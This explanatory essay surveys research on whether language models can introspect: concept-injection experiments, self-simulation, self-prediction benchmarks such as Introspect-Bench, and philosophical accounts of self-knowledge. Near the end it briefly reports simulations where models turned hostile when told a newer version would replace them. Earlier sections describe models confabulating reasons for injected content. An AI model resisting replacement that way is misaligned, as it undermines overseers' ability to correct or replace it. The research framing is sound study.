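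He then explained to the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he replaced the activations h at one layer with

h + αv

from just before the question until the end of the reply, with α setting the strength. On control trials he changed nothing. Another model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before it mentioned the concept, and also named the concept correctly. Without the rule about order, a model could start writing about bread and draw the obvious conclusion from its own words.

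Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best strength and layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. The released Claude models produced no false positives in 100 control trials, though their true rate could be as high as about 3 percent. As in Lindsey's thought experiment about "love", a vector for bread can push a model towards the word "bread" but doesn't by itself produce a "yes", so causal bypassing is less of a worry for detection than for naming.

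To test whether the model says yes merely to start talking about bread, Lindsey tried a version of the prompt that invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The rate was still 18 percent in 50 trials. Vectors with random directions had to be much larger, and even then the model reported something in only 9 of 100 trials. The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey only asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 replies suggested introspective awareness.

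In another experiment, closer to a situation that models face in use, Lindsey asked a model which word came to mind when it read a certain sentence, but wrote the reply himself with a random word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he injected the bread vector into the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on a trace of what it had been about to output, which Lindsey's injection had falsified. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) applies a similar idea to six reasoning models, and the injected beliefs took hold across all eight pairs of concepts tested.

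For Opus 4.1, this forgery worked best slightly past the middle of the network and had no effect at the layer where the model best detected injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that the model probably has several narrow mechanisms. He found no evidence of a general faculty, such as an inner sense, that can inspect any state.

### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Among coherent replies, Qwen claimed to detect a thought up to 53.9 percent of the time, when they injected the concept at layer 30. It named the right concept at most 13.9 percent of the time, when they injected at layer 70. Llama's highest rates were 31.7 percent for detection and 12.9 percent for naming the concept. Neither model gave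 a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials, so its true false-alarm rate could be almost 10 percent.

"Apple" made up 74.8 percent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept, and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. Qwen's other wrong guesses leaned towards concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was. If the models had partial access to the content of the injection, their mistakes should often be near misses instead, such as "river" for "ocean".

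Lederman and Mahowald also found ways to change naming without changing detection much. In one test, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen replied. Detection stayed nearly the same, but Qwen named the right concept far less often when the injection was in the later layers. In normal trials, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones could take more than 40. The most likely explanation is that Qwen first detects that something is off, then names a default word unless the injected vector has time to push the right one into the text. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's argument in the 1970s that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour.

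A model can also detect more than it reports. In Qwen and Llama trials where the model answered "no", the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection, but late layers then suppressed the difference. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found similar suppression in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected only during the first turn and asked about it in the second, so the model had to rely on stored traces. Adding accurate information to the prompt about how introspection might work in such a model raised detection from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

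### How detection works in one model

Macar and colleagues traced detection through Gemma3-27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. They mostly injected at layer 37 and used a tool that breaks a layer's computation into features, recurring patterns that respond to particular kinds of input. Two groups of features mattered for detection.

"Gate" features, in layers 45 and later, promote the answer "No". They are most active when there is no injection, and a strong injection in either direction along a concept vector reduces their activity. "Evidence carriers" respond to injections and sit mostly in the layers just after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of them, each sensitive to a different direction, and together they reduce the gates' activity. When Macar and colleagues reset the leading gates to the activity they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1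 percent. When they copied gate activity from injection trials into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1 percent of the time.

This looks much more like detecting that something is unusual than observing what it is. The mechanism is still more complex than the one-line threshold rule because it combines weak signals from many directions. Naming the concept relied on largely different mechanisms in later layers, which is consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's behavioral findings.

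Training on text alone did not produce the ability. The base version of Gemma, before training as an assistant, claimed to detect a thought on about 40 percent of trials whether or not one had been injected. To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested saved versions of another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B. Fine-tuning on good example answers did not help, and the model began to tell injections from controls only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. In the team's own training runs, the detection rate after DPO was 14.4 percentage points above the false alarm rate. When the preferences were shuffled at random, the difference was 0.6 points. The pairs did not need to cover any particular subject, and it is unknown why comparing answers has this effect.

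Other parts of assistant training hold detection back. Developers often train models to deny that they have thoughts or feelings. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations responsible for refusals, detection at a moderate strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. Adding one trained vector to the network raised detection by about 75 points on concepts not used in that training, with no false alarms. They also cite Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned a model directly for the task and got up to 95.5 percent detection and 71.2 percent correct naming. So the 20 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, measured on one model under one prompt, is weak evidence of what training could achieve. A low rate may also reflect a trained reluctance to say yes.

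### Alarms that go off for other reasons

A model that reports an injected thought may be detecting something other than an injection. In the original experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so correct answers can't show which of them the model detects. Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, in which they left the activations alone but started the prompt with text telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and had to bring it up in every response. Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought in 48.5 percent of these trials, compared with 10.9 percent of trials with a real injection.

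When Singh and colleagues offered "prompt manipulation" as a third possible answer, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injection. Under one wording, Llama-3.1-70B attributed real injections to an injection 40.2 percent of the time and to the prompt 37.6 percent of the time. The models' reports therefore don't seem to track interventions on activations in particular. They could still track something real about the model's state, since text about an obsession with sushi presumably changes the activations too. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine monitor could detect what is in a state without detecting its source. It is unclear how Claude would do, because they had no access to its activations.

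Other experiments are designed to separate these possibilities more cleanly. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injects concepts into models that process images. To be fully correct, a model's answer must list the injected concept as something it thought, but not as something it saw. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compares an injection with other disturbances matched for impact, which should help distinguish access to a particular state from general sensitivity to disruption.

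A more deflationary explanation is that injection just makes models less certain. Let d be the score of "yes" minus the score of "no". If these are the only possible answers, the softmax formula gives

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Suppose an injection raises d by 4 on every question. On "Is the Earth flat?", d might start at −10, and P(yes) rises from almost zero to 0.2 percent. On "Do you detect an injected thought?", d might start at −3, and P(yes) rises from 5 to 73 percent. A researcher who only counted the answers would conclude that injection affects only the question about thoughts. Lindsey checked for a general bias towards yes by counting answers to unrelated questions, so his check could have missed this shift.

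*Introspection or entropy?* therefore measures d itself, in 14 open models. On average, injection moved d by almost the same amount for the question about thoughts as for factual questions whose answer is no (difference 0.013, 95 percent confidence interval −0.14 to 0.16). For factual questions whose answer is yes, injection often pushed models towards no, as expected if injection increases uncertainty. Another test asked about a specific concept, such as oceans, after an injection of either that concept or an unrelated one. A yes answer was not significantly more likely in any of the 14 models when the concepts matched.

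The average combines very different results from individual models, from +4.14 for a small Qwen model to −2.83 for a bigger one. It also pools layers where detection works with layers where it doesn't. When Lederman and Mahowald checked simple questions whose answer was no, they found that injection made "yes" less likely relative to "no", the opposite of what the uncertainty account predicts. Macar and colleagues mention an experiment by Victor Godet in which a model detected injections better than chance on a task with no yes-or-no answer. Uncertainty probably explains some of the apparent detection in open models, but not all of it. The evidence that these models can identify the content of an injected state is much weaker than the evidence that they can detect its presence.

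### Whose state is it?

Some philosophers would deny that even a perfect detector of this kind introspects. They argue that introspection needs a subject who persists over time, with the psychological continuity that connects a person's memories and intentions, and that current models have no such subject. They also point to a kind of error that people can't make when they ascribe mental states to themselves. Suppose you see a broken arm in the tangle after a bicycle crash and think that your arm is broken. You could be right that an arm is broken but wrong about whose it is. If you feel pain and think that you are in pain, you can't make that mistake. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. They argue that a model's statements about itself lack this immunity because they rest on public text that would support the same conclusions about another system.

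Models do make such mistakes. Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into a model and asked it whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, the model answered yes about as often as when asked about itself. Even at a setting where yes answers were clearly more common for the question about itself, Qwen answered 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed in 16.3 percent of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

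*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives a reason to expect models to confuse what "I" refers to. They learn mostly from text that other people wrote, where "I" refers to somebody else. When a network continues a Reddit thread about mental imagery, there is no reason to expect it to describe its own internal states, even if it has access to them. Macar and colleagues found that the role Gemma plays affects detection. Detection was best in the normal chat format. It was lower but still free of false alarms when they swapped the roles of user and assistant, while a dialogue between Alice and Bob led the model to report thoughts that weren't there.

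So models don't have this immunity, and their reports can be wrong about whose state they describe, as human reports of pain can't. Such reports can still be useful if somebody checks how often they are right. The missing subject matters less for knowledge of a policy, because a model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, and so its policy persists even if nothing like a person does. The word "you" in a question does have to lead to a report about the policy of the network that answers it, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

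### From a present state to a policy

All these experiments concern a state that exists while the model answers. Lindsey would reserve "introspection" for knowledge of such states, and he prefers "self-modeling" or "self-knowledge" for claims about how a model would respond in some scenario. The distinction matters because a model might detect a planted thought about bread every time and still be unable to predict whether it would take a gamble.

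Let P again be a lottery prompt and Q a question about how the model handles lotteries. The answer to Q can draw only on activations that arise while the model processes Q, but the policy on lotteries depends on activations that arise while it processes P. The model can report its policy by direct readout only if some state z is present during Q and the same kind of state tilts the model towards the gamble during P, across many different lotteries. The model must also report what z does, not just that z is present.

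Concept injection offers little support for that last step, because the open models mostly detected that something was unusual and then guessed what it was. The detection mechanism also seems to respond to activations that don't fit their context. If training has made a model gamble on every lottery, the activations behind that habit are normal for the model, so the mechanism would not flag them. The ability to detect injections may therefore not carry over to dispositions. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* makes a similar point with a hypothetical example. Developers could surely train a model to count how often its activations at neighbouring positions are exact copies of each other, but there is no reason to expect that model to be good at other introspective tasks.

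The extra premise is most plausible where a disposition has a simple, constant cause. Wang and colleagues, whose work Lindsey discusses, made a model prefer risky options by training only a single vector added to its activations, and the model could still describe its preference. In this setup, the same vector can be present when the model faces a lottery and when someone asks about its attitude to risk, so z exists and researchers know what it is. But the vector could make the word "risky" more likely in any answer, including the answer to Q. The report would then be true through causal bypassing.

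## Self-simulation, or finding out by running the policy

Self-simulation works much as a person might answer "Would you take that job?" by imagining the offer and finding that she accepts. Unlike direct readout, it doesn't depend on a state that is active both when the network behaves a certain way and when it is asked about that behaviour.

### Considering the world instead of the mind

In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans remarked that if someone asks whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he attends to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as he would if asked whether there will be one. He considers armies and treaties rather than his own mind. Philosophers call accounts built on this remark transparency accounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection, their proponents generally apply them to belief but disagree about what else they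 cover.

Alex Byrne, in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), treats the step as an inference from p to "I believe that p". Anyone who makes this inference must already believe p, so the conclusion is true even when p is false, although p does not logically imply it. Someone who trusts a fortune-teller's promise that she will meet a beautiful stranger may be wrong about the stranger, but she is right that she believes she will meet one. The method works only for oneself, because the fact that it will rain is a poor reason to conclude that André believes it will. Byrne calls this kind of access "peculiar" and distinguishes it from privileged access, which concerns reliability.

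A language model could answer "Do you believe that Berlin is the capital of Germany?" in the same way. It would process the question about Berlin as usual and attach "I believe" to the answer, without representing any belief as its own.

Desires and intentions are harder to explain. Byrne suggests that people move from "going to the concert is desirable" to "I want to go". For intentions, he first considers a move from "this is the best option" to "I intend to do it", but finds two problems. A listless person may know that the dinner party is the best option and still not intend to go. Someone mixing a drink may intend to pour the vodka before the orange juice while thinking both orders equally good. He then proposes starting from "I will do it", but a marathon runner knows that she will wear down her shoes without intending to. Byrne therefore rules out the inference when the belief about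 what one will do rests on evidence. Shimamura (2021), in *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation*, argues that attempts by Byrne and others to extend the account to desire fail because they either don't explain why people are authorities on their own desires or no longer rely on looking outward.

A model can learn its policy by considering what is good only if the policy follows its judgements of what is good. For example, if the gambling model is asked whether it prefers gambles, it might consider the merits of gambling, decide that a certain 50 dollars is the prudent choice, and answer that it prefers safety, even though its adapter would still make it gamble.

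### Using oneself as the model

The philosopher Robert Gordon broadened Evans's method into what he calls an ascent routine. *Ascent routines for propositional attitudes* (Gordon, 2007) proposes that a speaker reports an attitude by reusing the process that would produce a simpler utterance. To say which ice cream she wants, she thinks about the flavours rather than her desires. Alvin Goldman objected that this covers little besides belief and doesn't explain how people tell a hope from a desire without recognising which one they have. Gordon replied that the objection depends on an assumption his account can do without. He also cited research on how children first use words for attitudes as support.

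Gordon and Goldman helped found the simulation theory of how people understand each other. On this theory, a chess player predicts his opponent's move by imagining being in her position and running his own decision-making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes how their accounts differ. Goldman's has three stages: the player simulates a decision, introspects to identify the kind of state he has produced, and attributes that state to the opponent. Gordon leaves out the second stage, so the player imagines being the opponent and asks what to do.

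Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is a form of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines depends on what he knows about physics. Goldman and Jane Heal answered that this holds for bridges but not for systems similar to the simulator, because the simulator can run the same process itself instead of reasoning about it. Gordon (2025) argues similarly in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* that a system that can stand in for others like it has little need for a theory of them.

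A network that simulates itself has the same weights as its target, so the two are as similar as possible. But a network could also predict its answer from what it has learned about AI assistants, as Dennett describes. Susan Hurley's criterion separates the two cases. A person who pictures a banana by reusing her visual system simulates seeing one, while someone who works out the same image from a theory of vision does not. For a network, the question is whether the computation that would produce the reply also produces the prediction. A correct prediction isn't enough to show this, since either method could produce one.

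Heal limits simulation to transitions that make sense given the content of the mental states involved. You can simulate someone's decision to order sushi, but to predict how a drug would affect her, you need to know about the drug. By the same reasoning, a model can't use simulation to find out how it would behave with an adapter that nobody has attached.

Simulation also doesn't supply the reasons for an action. Suppose a model rejects a loan application partly because of the applicant's race. The model may correctly predict the rejection by running the case again. If it then looks in the application for facts that count against the loan, it will find a low income or a missed payment. Gordon holds that people normally explain actions by citing facts, as in "she stepped aside because there was a puddle". That works when the puddle is why she stepped aside. In the loan case, the model would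 predict its decision correctly but explain it wrongly, because the explanation would leave out the applicant's race.

### A written draft and a latent one

A language model can simulate itself by drafting an answer in its chain of thought, then reading the draft and describing it. But the draft is only one sample from the policy. If the model would gamble 60 percent of the time, a single draft shows either a gamble or a safe choice, which isn't enough to estimate that percentage. With 100 independent drafts, the typical error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. Anyone who reads a draft can describe it as well as the model can, so any advantage the model has comes from being able to produce the draft.

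In the latent form, the model computes both the answer and the requested property of the answer before it outputs any tokens. Only this form could meet the definition of f-introspection, which rules out written reasoning.

### Would the second character be a vowel?

One model continued the earlier prompt "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd". Someone now asks that model whether the second character of its continuation would be a vowel, and allows only "Yes" or "No". The table uses invented layer numbers to show how a 60-layer network might reach "Yes".

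| Layers | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | Combine the tokens and separate the imagined prompt from the question about it |
| 11–38 | Work out how the reply would begin: "Kingdom" |
| 39–46 | Retrieve the second letter of "Kingdom": "i" |
| 47–50 | Classify "i" as a vowel |
| 51–60 | Raise the score of "Yes" and keep "Kingdom" from becoming the output |

The third step is harder than it looks because the network handles "Kingdom" as a single token, so it must have learned the spelling as a fact about that token.

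Let a be the layer at which the first word is settled, b the number of layers needed for everything after that, and L the total. The latent form can work only if

a + b ≤ L

In the table, a is 38 and b is 22, so the two just fit in the available layers. If "Kingdom" emerged only at layer 45, the network would run out of layers, though it could still complete the sentence. Ordinary replies don't require a network to settle its answer early, because the answer only has to be ready at the end.

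Layers also run in a fixed order. Suppose the network looks up spellings in layers 5 to 15, because in training the word was usually in the input. That circuit can't spell a word that first emerges at layer 38, so the network would need a second copy of the circuit in later layers. A longer prompt doesn't help much, because each token's position can only draw on what earlier positions have computed up to the same depth. Writing the word out does help, because once the model outputs "Kingdom", the word goes back in at layer 1 and the whole network is available to spell it.

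### Long replies

Predicting the end of a long reply in a single forward pass is much harder. A rollout of 300 tokens in a 60-layer network passes through up to 300 × 60 = 18,000 layers in sequence, because each token can depend on all the earlier ones. A forecast made in one forward pass goes through only 60. If the reply works through a calculation in which every step needs the previous result, and no shortcut exists, the forward pass can't reproduce it.

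Random sampling also makes it harder for a network to predict its own behavior. If a reply has 100 points at which two continuations are equally likely, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible replies, or about 10³⁰. To state how likely the reply is to end in a refusal, the network would have to average over all of them or know something that makes the average unnecessary.

A model can often predict something about a long reply, such as that it will be in English, without producing any of it. A forward pass also does a great deal of computation in parallel, so a model can make a correct forecast about a long rollout. Such a forecast is evidence that the model has a shortcut, not that it runs a miniature version of the whole rollout.

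### Introspect-Bench

Naphade and colleagues built a set of 796 test items, Introspect-Bench, to measure what models can predict about themselves. It has four tasks:

- **K-th word.** The model predicts the K-th word of its own reply to a creative writing prompt. K runs from 1 to 10 in the main description, but only to 3 in the detailed one.
- **Ethical dilemmas.** The model predicts, without written reasoning, how it will divide its probability between two actions after reasoning.
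- **Prompt reconstruction.** The model gets one of its own replies and has to pick the question that produced it from several paraphrases.
- **Heads-Up.** The model writes ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of it has to guess the word.

The first task is closest to the vowel question. Ten models scored between 38.2 and 60.4 percent on it. The model has to do more than start its reply only when K is above 1. Heads-Up was too easy to show differences between the models, which all scored above 90 percent. It also doesn't require prediction, since two copies of a network share the same associations between words.

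Naphade and colleagues then compared how well models predicted themselves with how well other models predicted them. Self-prediction was more accurate, with p = 0.021, so a gap at least this large would arise about 2 percent of the time if there were no real advantage. They don't name the statistical test. Their table of scores also has a separate row for self-prediction, whose average of 64.2 percent is below that of five of the ten models. That is hard to reconcile with a robust advantage unless the rows measure different things. The other models also had no training on the target's behaviour, so they weren't matched outsiders. The result is modest evidence for self-simulation.

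In a further experiment, Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to begin its replies with arbitrary labels. The model then did better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", which was not in its training. They conclude that ordinary training can produce self-prediction as a by-product. A model can also get the first word right by just answering the original question, so the results for the second word are more informative.

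### Predicting a decision before reasoning about it

The dilemmas test the longest forecasts. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas by combining six moral conflicts, such as loyalty against truth, with different relationships, settings and complications. They kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most clearly. For each, they collected three distributions over actions A and B: p, the average after ten rounds of written reasoning; p′, the model's prediction of p, made without written reasoning; and p*, its immediate "gut" answer.

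They compared these with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how badly a distribution q stands in for p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

The sum runs over the two actions. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when q gives a low probability to an action that p makes likely. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.8 after reasoning (p), having predicted 0.7 (p′), and gives it 0.4 without reasoning (p*). Then KL(p ‖ p′) is about 0.03 and KL(p ‖ p*) is about 0.33, so the prediction is much closer to p than the answer without reasoning is.

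GPT 5.2 showed this pattern on average. Naphade and colleagues take it as definitive evidence that models have latent access to their long-term policy. But the gut answer is a weak baseline. The prediction prompt mentions step-by-step reasoning and tells the model to consider its own biases, which may make its first answer more considered. If reasoning usually moves a model towards the more considered choice, this would bring the first answer closer to p even if the model simulates nothing.

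Naphade and colleagues' results from inside Qwen3-32B support the same conclusion. They used the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into token scores as if that layer were the last, and found that the prediction run and the gut run diverged at layer 60 of 64. The runs differed in attention, the mechanism by which each position takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions. The final position put a weight of 0.059 on itself in the gut run and 0.008 in the prediction run, where the weights were spread more evenly over the text. Entropy, a measure of this spread, was 0.53 higher on average in the prediction run. Putting the prediction run's attention pattern into the gut run reproduced 23.9 percent of the shift between A and B.

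So about a quarter of the shift comes from taking in more of the dilemma, and the source of the rest is unknown. Naphade and colleagues conjecture that the wider attention leads to a more careful and broad analysis, which would mean the model is thinking harder about the dilemma rather than running its future reasoning. The divergence also comes very late, but that alone is weak evidence against simulation, because the simulated choice would itself be the answer here and need no further processing.

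A better test would use a model whose written reasoning leads to a different answer than careful thought would. For example, researchers could train a model to reverse its first inclination whenever it reasons in writing about medical cases. Giving a more careful first answer would not predict the reversal, so a model that did predict it would have some real grasp of its later behaviour. For the present data, the simpler explanation is that the model gives a more careful first answer.

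### When the imagined case isn't the real one

A simulation can also go wrong because the model runs its policy on the wrong input. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and ran each case without that information to see what each model would decide. Then they asked the models to decide as if they didn't know the person's race or gender.

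The table shows the average distance from the truly blind answer, measured in the score of "yes" minus the score of "no".

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted version added to the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

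The request for a self-simulation produced the worst match, with a distance of 9.24, which changes the odds of "yes" by a factor of about 10,000. The instructions had some value for fairness because they reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they moved the models' answers away from what the models would really have decided. People have a similar weakness called hindsight bias. Once they know something, they misjudge what they would have thought without knowing it.

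Unlike people, a model can call a fresh copy of itself. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen a tool that sends a prompt to such a copy and returns the reply, which is literal self-simulation. When asked what it would have decided without the information, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 35 percent of cases and Qwen in 8 percent. Sometimes the models described the case but left out the question, as if the copy could see the conversation.

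Even literal simulation depends on running the right cases. In Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a generator wrote scenarios resembling those of nine behavioural tests, and twelve models responded to them. The models' rates of misbehaviour in these imitations had an average correlation of only 0.14 with their rates under the real conditions, though the correlation was 0.56 for one test, on harmful behaviour by AI agents. Both rates came from running the policy itself, so the weak correlation must come largely from the choice of cases and from measurement noise.

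### Knowledge of the policy, or one more use of it?

A comedian who can time a joke but can't explain how could still answer "Would you pause before the last word?" by running through the joke in her head. It seems odd to say this means she knows her policy for timing jokes, since she has only used it once more and watched what happened. Similarly, a model that simulates itself learns one output at a time, from a policy that covers more inputs than it could ever run. It won't discover a dangerous response to a case that nobody thought to imagine.

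Blandfort and Pawar think training in self-prediction transfers so poorly because it can connect a report to a property of one reply, which is present in the forward pass that produces the reply, but not to a rate across hundreds of conversations, such as how often a model gives in to pressure. In their experiments, training on single prompts improved predictions about single prompts but not about dispositions. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* mentions a similar gap in earlier work by Laine and colleagues, where models predicted their own outputs fairly well but were barely above chance at predicting which of two equally applicable rules they would follow.

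Self-simulation is well grounded. If an adapter changes the policy, the simulation changes too, because the same weights produce both. Evans's example is also a reason not to demand more, since someone who finds out what he believes about a third world war by thinking about the war still knows what he believes. The model's answer to "What would you do here?" can be knowledge in the same sense, and the model can use it to plan. But it would still not know the general pattern in its behavior or the reasons for that pattern. It could learn the pattern only by running many cases and drawing a conclusion from the results.

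Binder and colleagues suggest that their models might simulate their own forward passes. Singh and colleagues accept that a model which does this has privileged access, but they don't count it as introspection in their strong sense. An outsider would need the weights or access to the model to do the same. But anyone who can send the model prompts can run the case itself, with about as much effort as asking and without the risk that the word "suppose" changes the result. Asking therefore has a practical advantage mainly where researchers can't stage the case, such as one in which a model has real control over a company's money. In those cases nobody can check how closely the imagined input resembles the real one.

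## Inference from one's own outputs

If a model replies to a hundred imagined lotteries and counts how often it gambles, only producing the replies is simulation. Anyone with the same replies could count them, and self-inference consists entirely of steps like this. Some philosophers and psychologists think people learn most of what they know about themselves by self-inference.

### Brown bread and dull tasks

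In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argued that people find out about themselves much as they find out about others. A man learns that he is vain from what he does and from what he catches himself saying. He has more to go on than his neighbours, since he is always there, but Ryle thought this was only a difference of degree, and the neighbours may well notice his vanity before he does.

In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem turned a similar idea into a testable theory. His self-perception theory holds that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour and its circumstances when their internal cues are weak or ambiguous. A man asked whether he likes brown bread may answer that he must, since he is always eating it, and his wife could draw the same conclusion from the same evidence.

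Bem used the theory to reinterpret an experiment by Leon Festinger and J. Merrill Carlsmith, who had students do dull tasks and then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next student that the tasks were fun. The students who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable. Festinger and Carlsmith attributed this to discomfort at having lied for so little. But when Bem described the situation to outsiders, who had no discomfort to relieve, they guessed the same pattern of ratings. The students could have reasoned as the outsiders did, that someone who praises a task for $1 probably likes it.

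*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write shifted towards the view in their essay without noticing. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion, while a control group remembered correctly.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

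Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment was partly an accident. They had tried to influence shoppers by changing how garments smelled, which didn't work, but they found that position affected people's choices. In one version, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

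Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly have caused it, using theories they share with the people around them, rather than by remembering how they made it. Sheerness is a plausible reason to like a pair of stockings, unlike their place on the table. When the explanation is false and the speaker sincerely believes it, psychologists call it confabulation.

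The experiment has other possible interpretations. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection are mistaken about what it is supposed to reveal. A shopper may know that the last pair strikes her as the best without knowing why.

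An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows bears more directly on self-inference because it included outside observers. Women read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts in it, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities, then estimated how much each fact had influenced each rating. The observers, who never saw the file, read a one-line description of each fact and guessed its influence. The table shows the correlations.

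| Rating | Women's estimates with observers' guesses | Women's estimates with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |

The women were right about the intelligence rating, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Most people know that academic credentials make a person seem intelligent. On the other ratings, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's, which is close to the standard of a matched outsider.

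Each of these correlations compares only five averages, one per fact, so it could fail to show that an individual woman had real insight into her own ratings. Critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that the women had some access to their reasons. It still seems safe to conclude that a person can describe herself accurately, and feel sure of the description, by a method that a stranger could have used equally well.

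### Thoughts that never show

The standard objection is that we know thoughts we never acted on. If you decide on the bus to leave your job, tell nobody and go to work as usual, you know you made the decision even though nothing in your behaviour shows it.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers answers this in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He thinks people interpret their own minds with the same system that evolved for interpreting other people's. It works from sensory information, including inner speech and mental images as well as behaviour. On the bus, the words "I'm going to quit" may have gone through your head along with a picture of your boss's face. The same words could have been a joke or a daydream, so they are not the decision itself. You interpret them as a decision so quickly that you seem to observe it directly.

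Carruthers draws support from patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. Experimenters showed the instruction "Walk!" only to the right half of one patient's brain, and he got up. The left half, which controls speech, had not received the instruction. When they asked him where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke, apparently with no sense that he was guessing.

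Reports of thoughts without any words or images are a problem for Carruthers's account. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt collected many such reports by giving volunteers a beeper and asking what was in their minds when it went off. Carruthers replies that a quick, unconscious interpretation of the situation could produce these reports too. A woman who is staring at a price tag when the beeper sounds will naturally say she was wondering about the price. This explanation is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because there is almost always something in the situation to interpret.

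### What a model has to go on

In Carruthers's view, people still have a good deal of evidence that nobody else has, because others can't hear their inner speech. Nisbett and Wilson also allow for private knowledge. In their example, a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. His explanation is mostly a guess about why people enjoy parties, but he can at least check from memory that his six worst enemies were absent.

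A language model has very little evidence of this private kind. The nearest thing it has to inner speech is its written reasoning, which anyone with the full log can read, though companies often hide it from ordinary users. Its memory of the conversation is the transcript, which other people can also read. The activations at earlier positions contain more information than the text, but a report that drew on them would be direct readout, not self-inference.

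The model also gets information from two sources outside the conversation. Its training data include a lot of text about AI systems, from research papers to science fiction. Developers also describe the model to itself, through fine-tuning or in a system prompt, which is text they place before the conversation. A system prompt might contain the model's name, the date and an instruction to be cautious with money.

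Descriptions of this kind can change the policy they describe. *The Artificial Self* discusses simulations in which researchers provoked hostile behaviour by telling models that a newer version was about to replace their weights, and framing this as death. A model that identifies with its whole family of models could treat the same event more like growing older. Telling a model that it is its weights, or that it is the whole family, can change its actions as much as giving it different goals. If a system prompt calls a model cautious and the model then turns down a gamble, its report "I am cautious" is true, but the prompt may have caused both the report and the caution.

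### Fresh inference and stored descriptions

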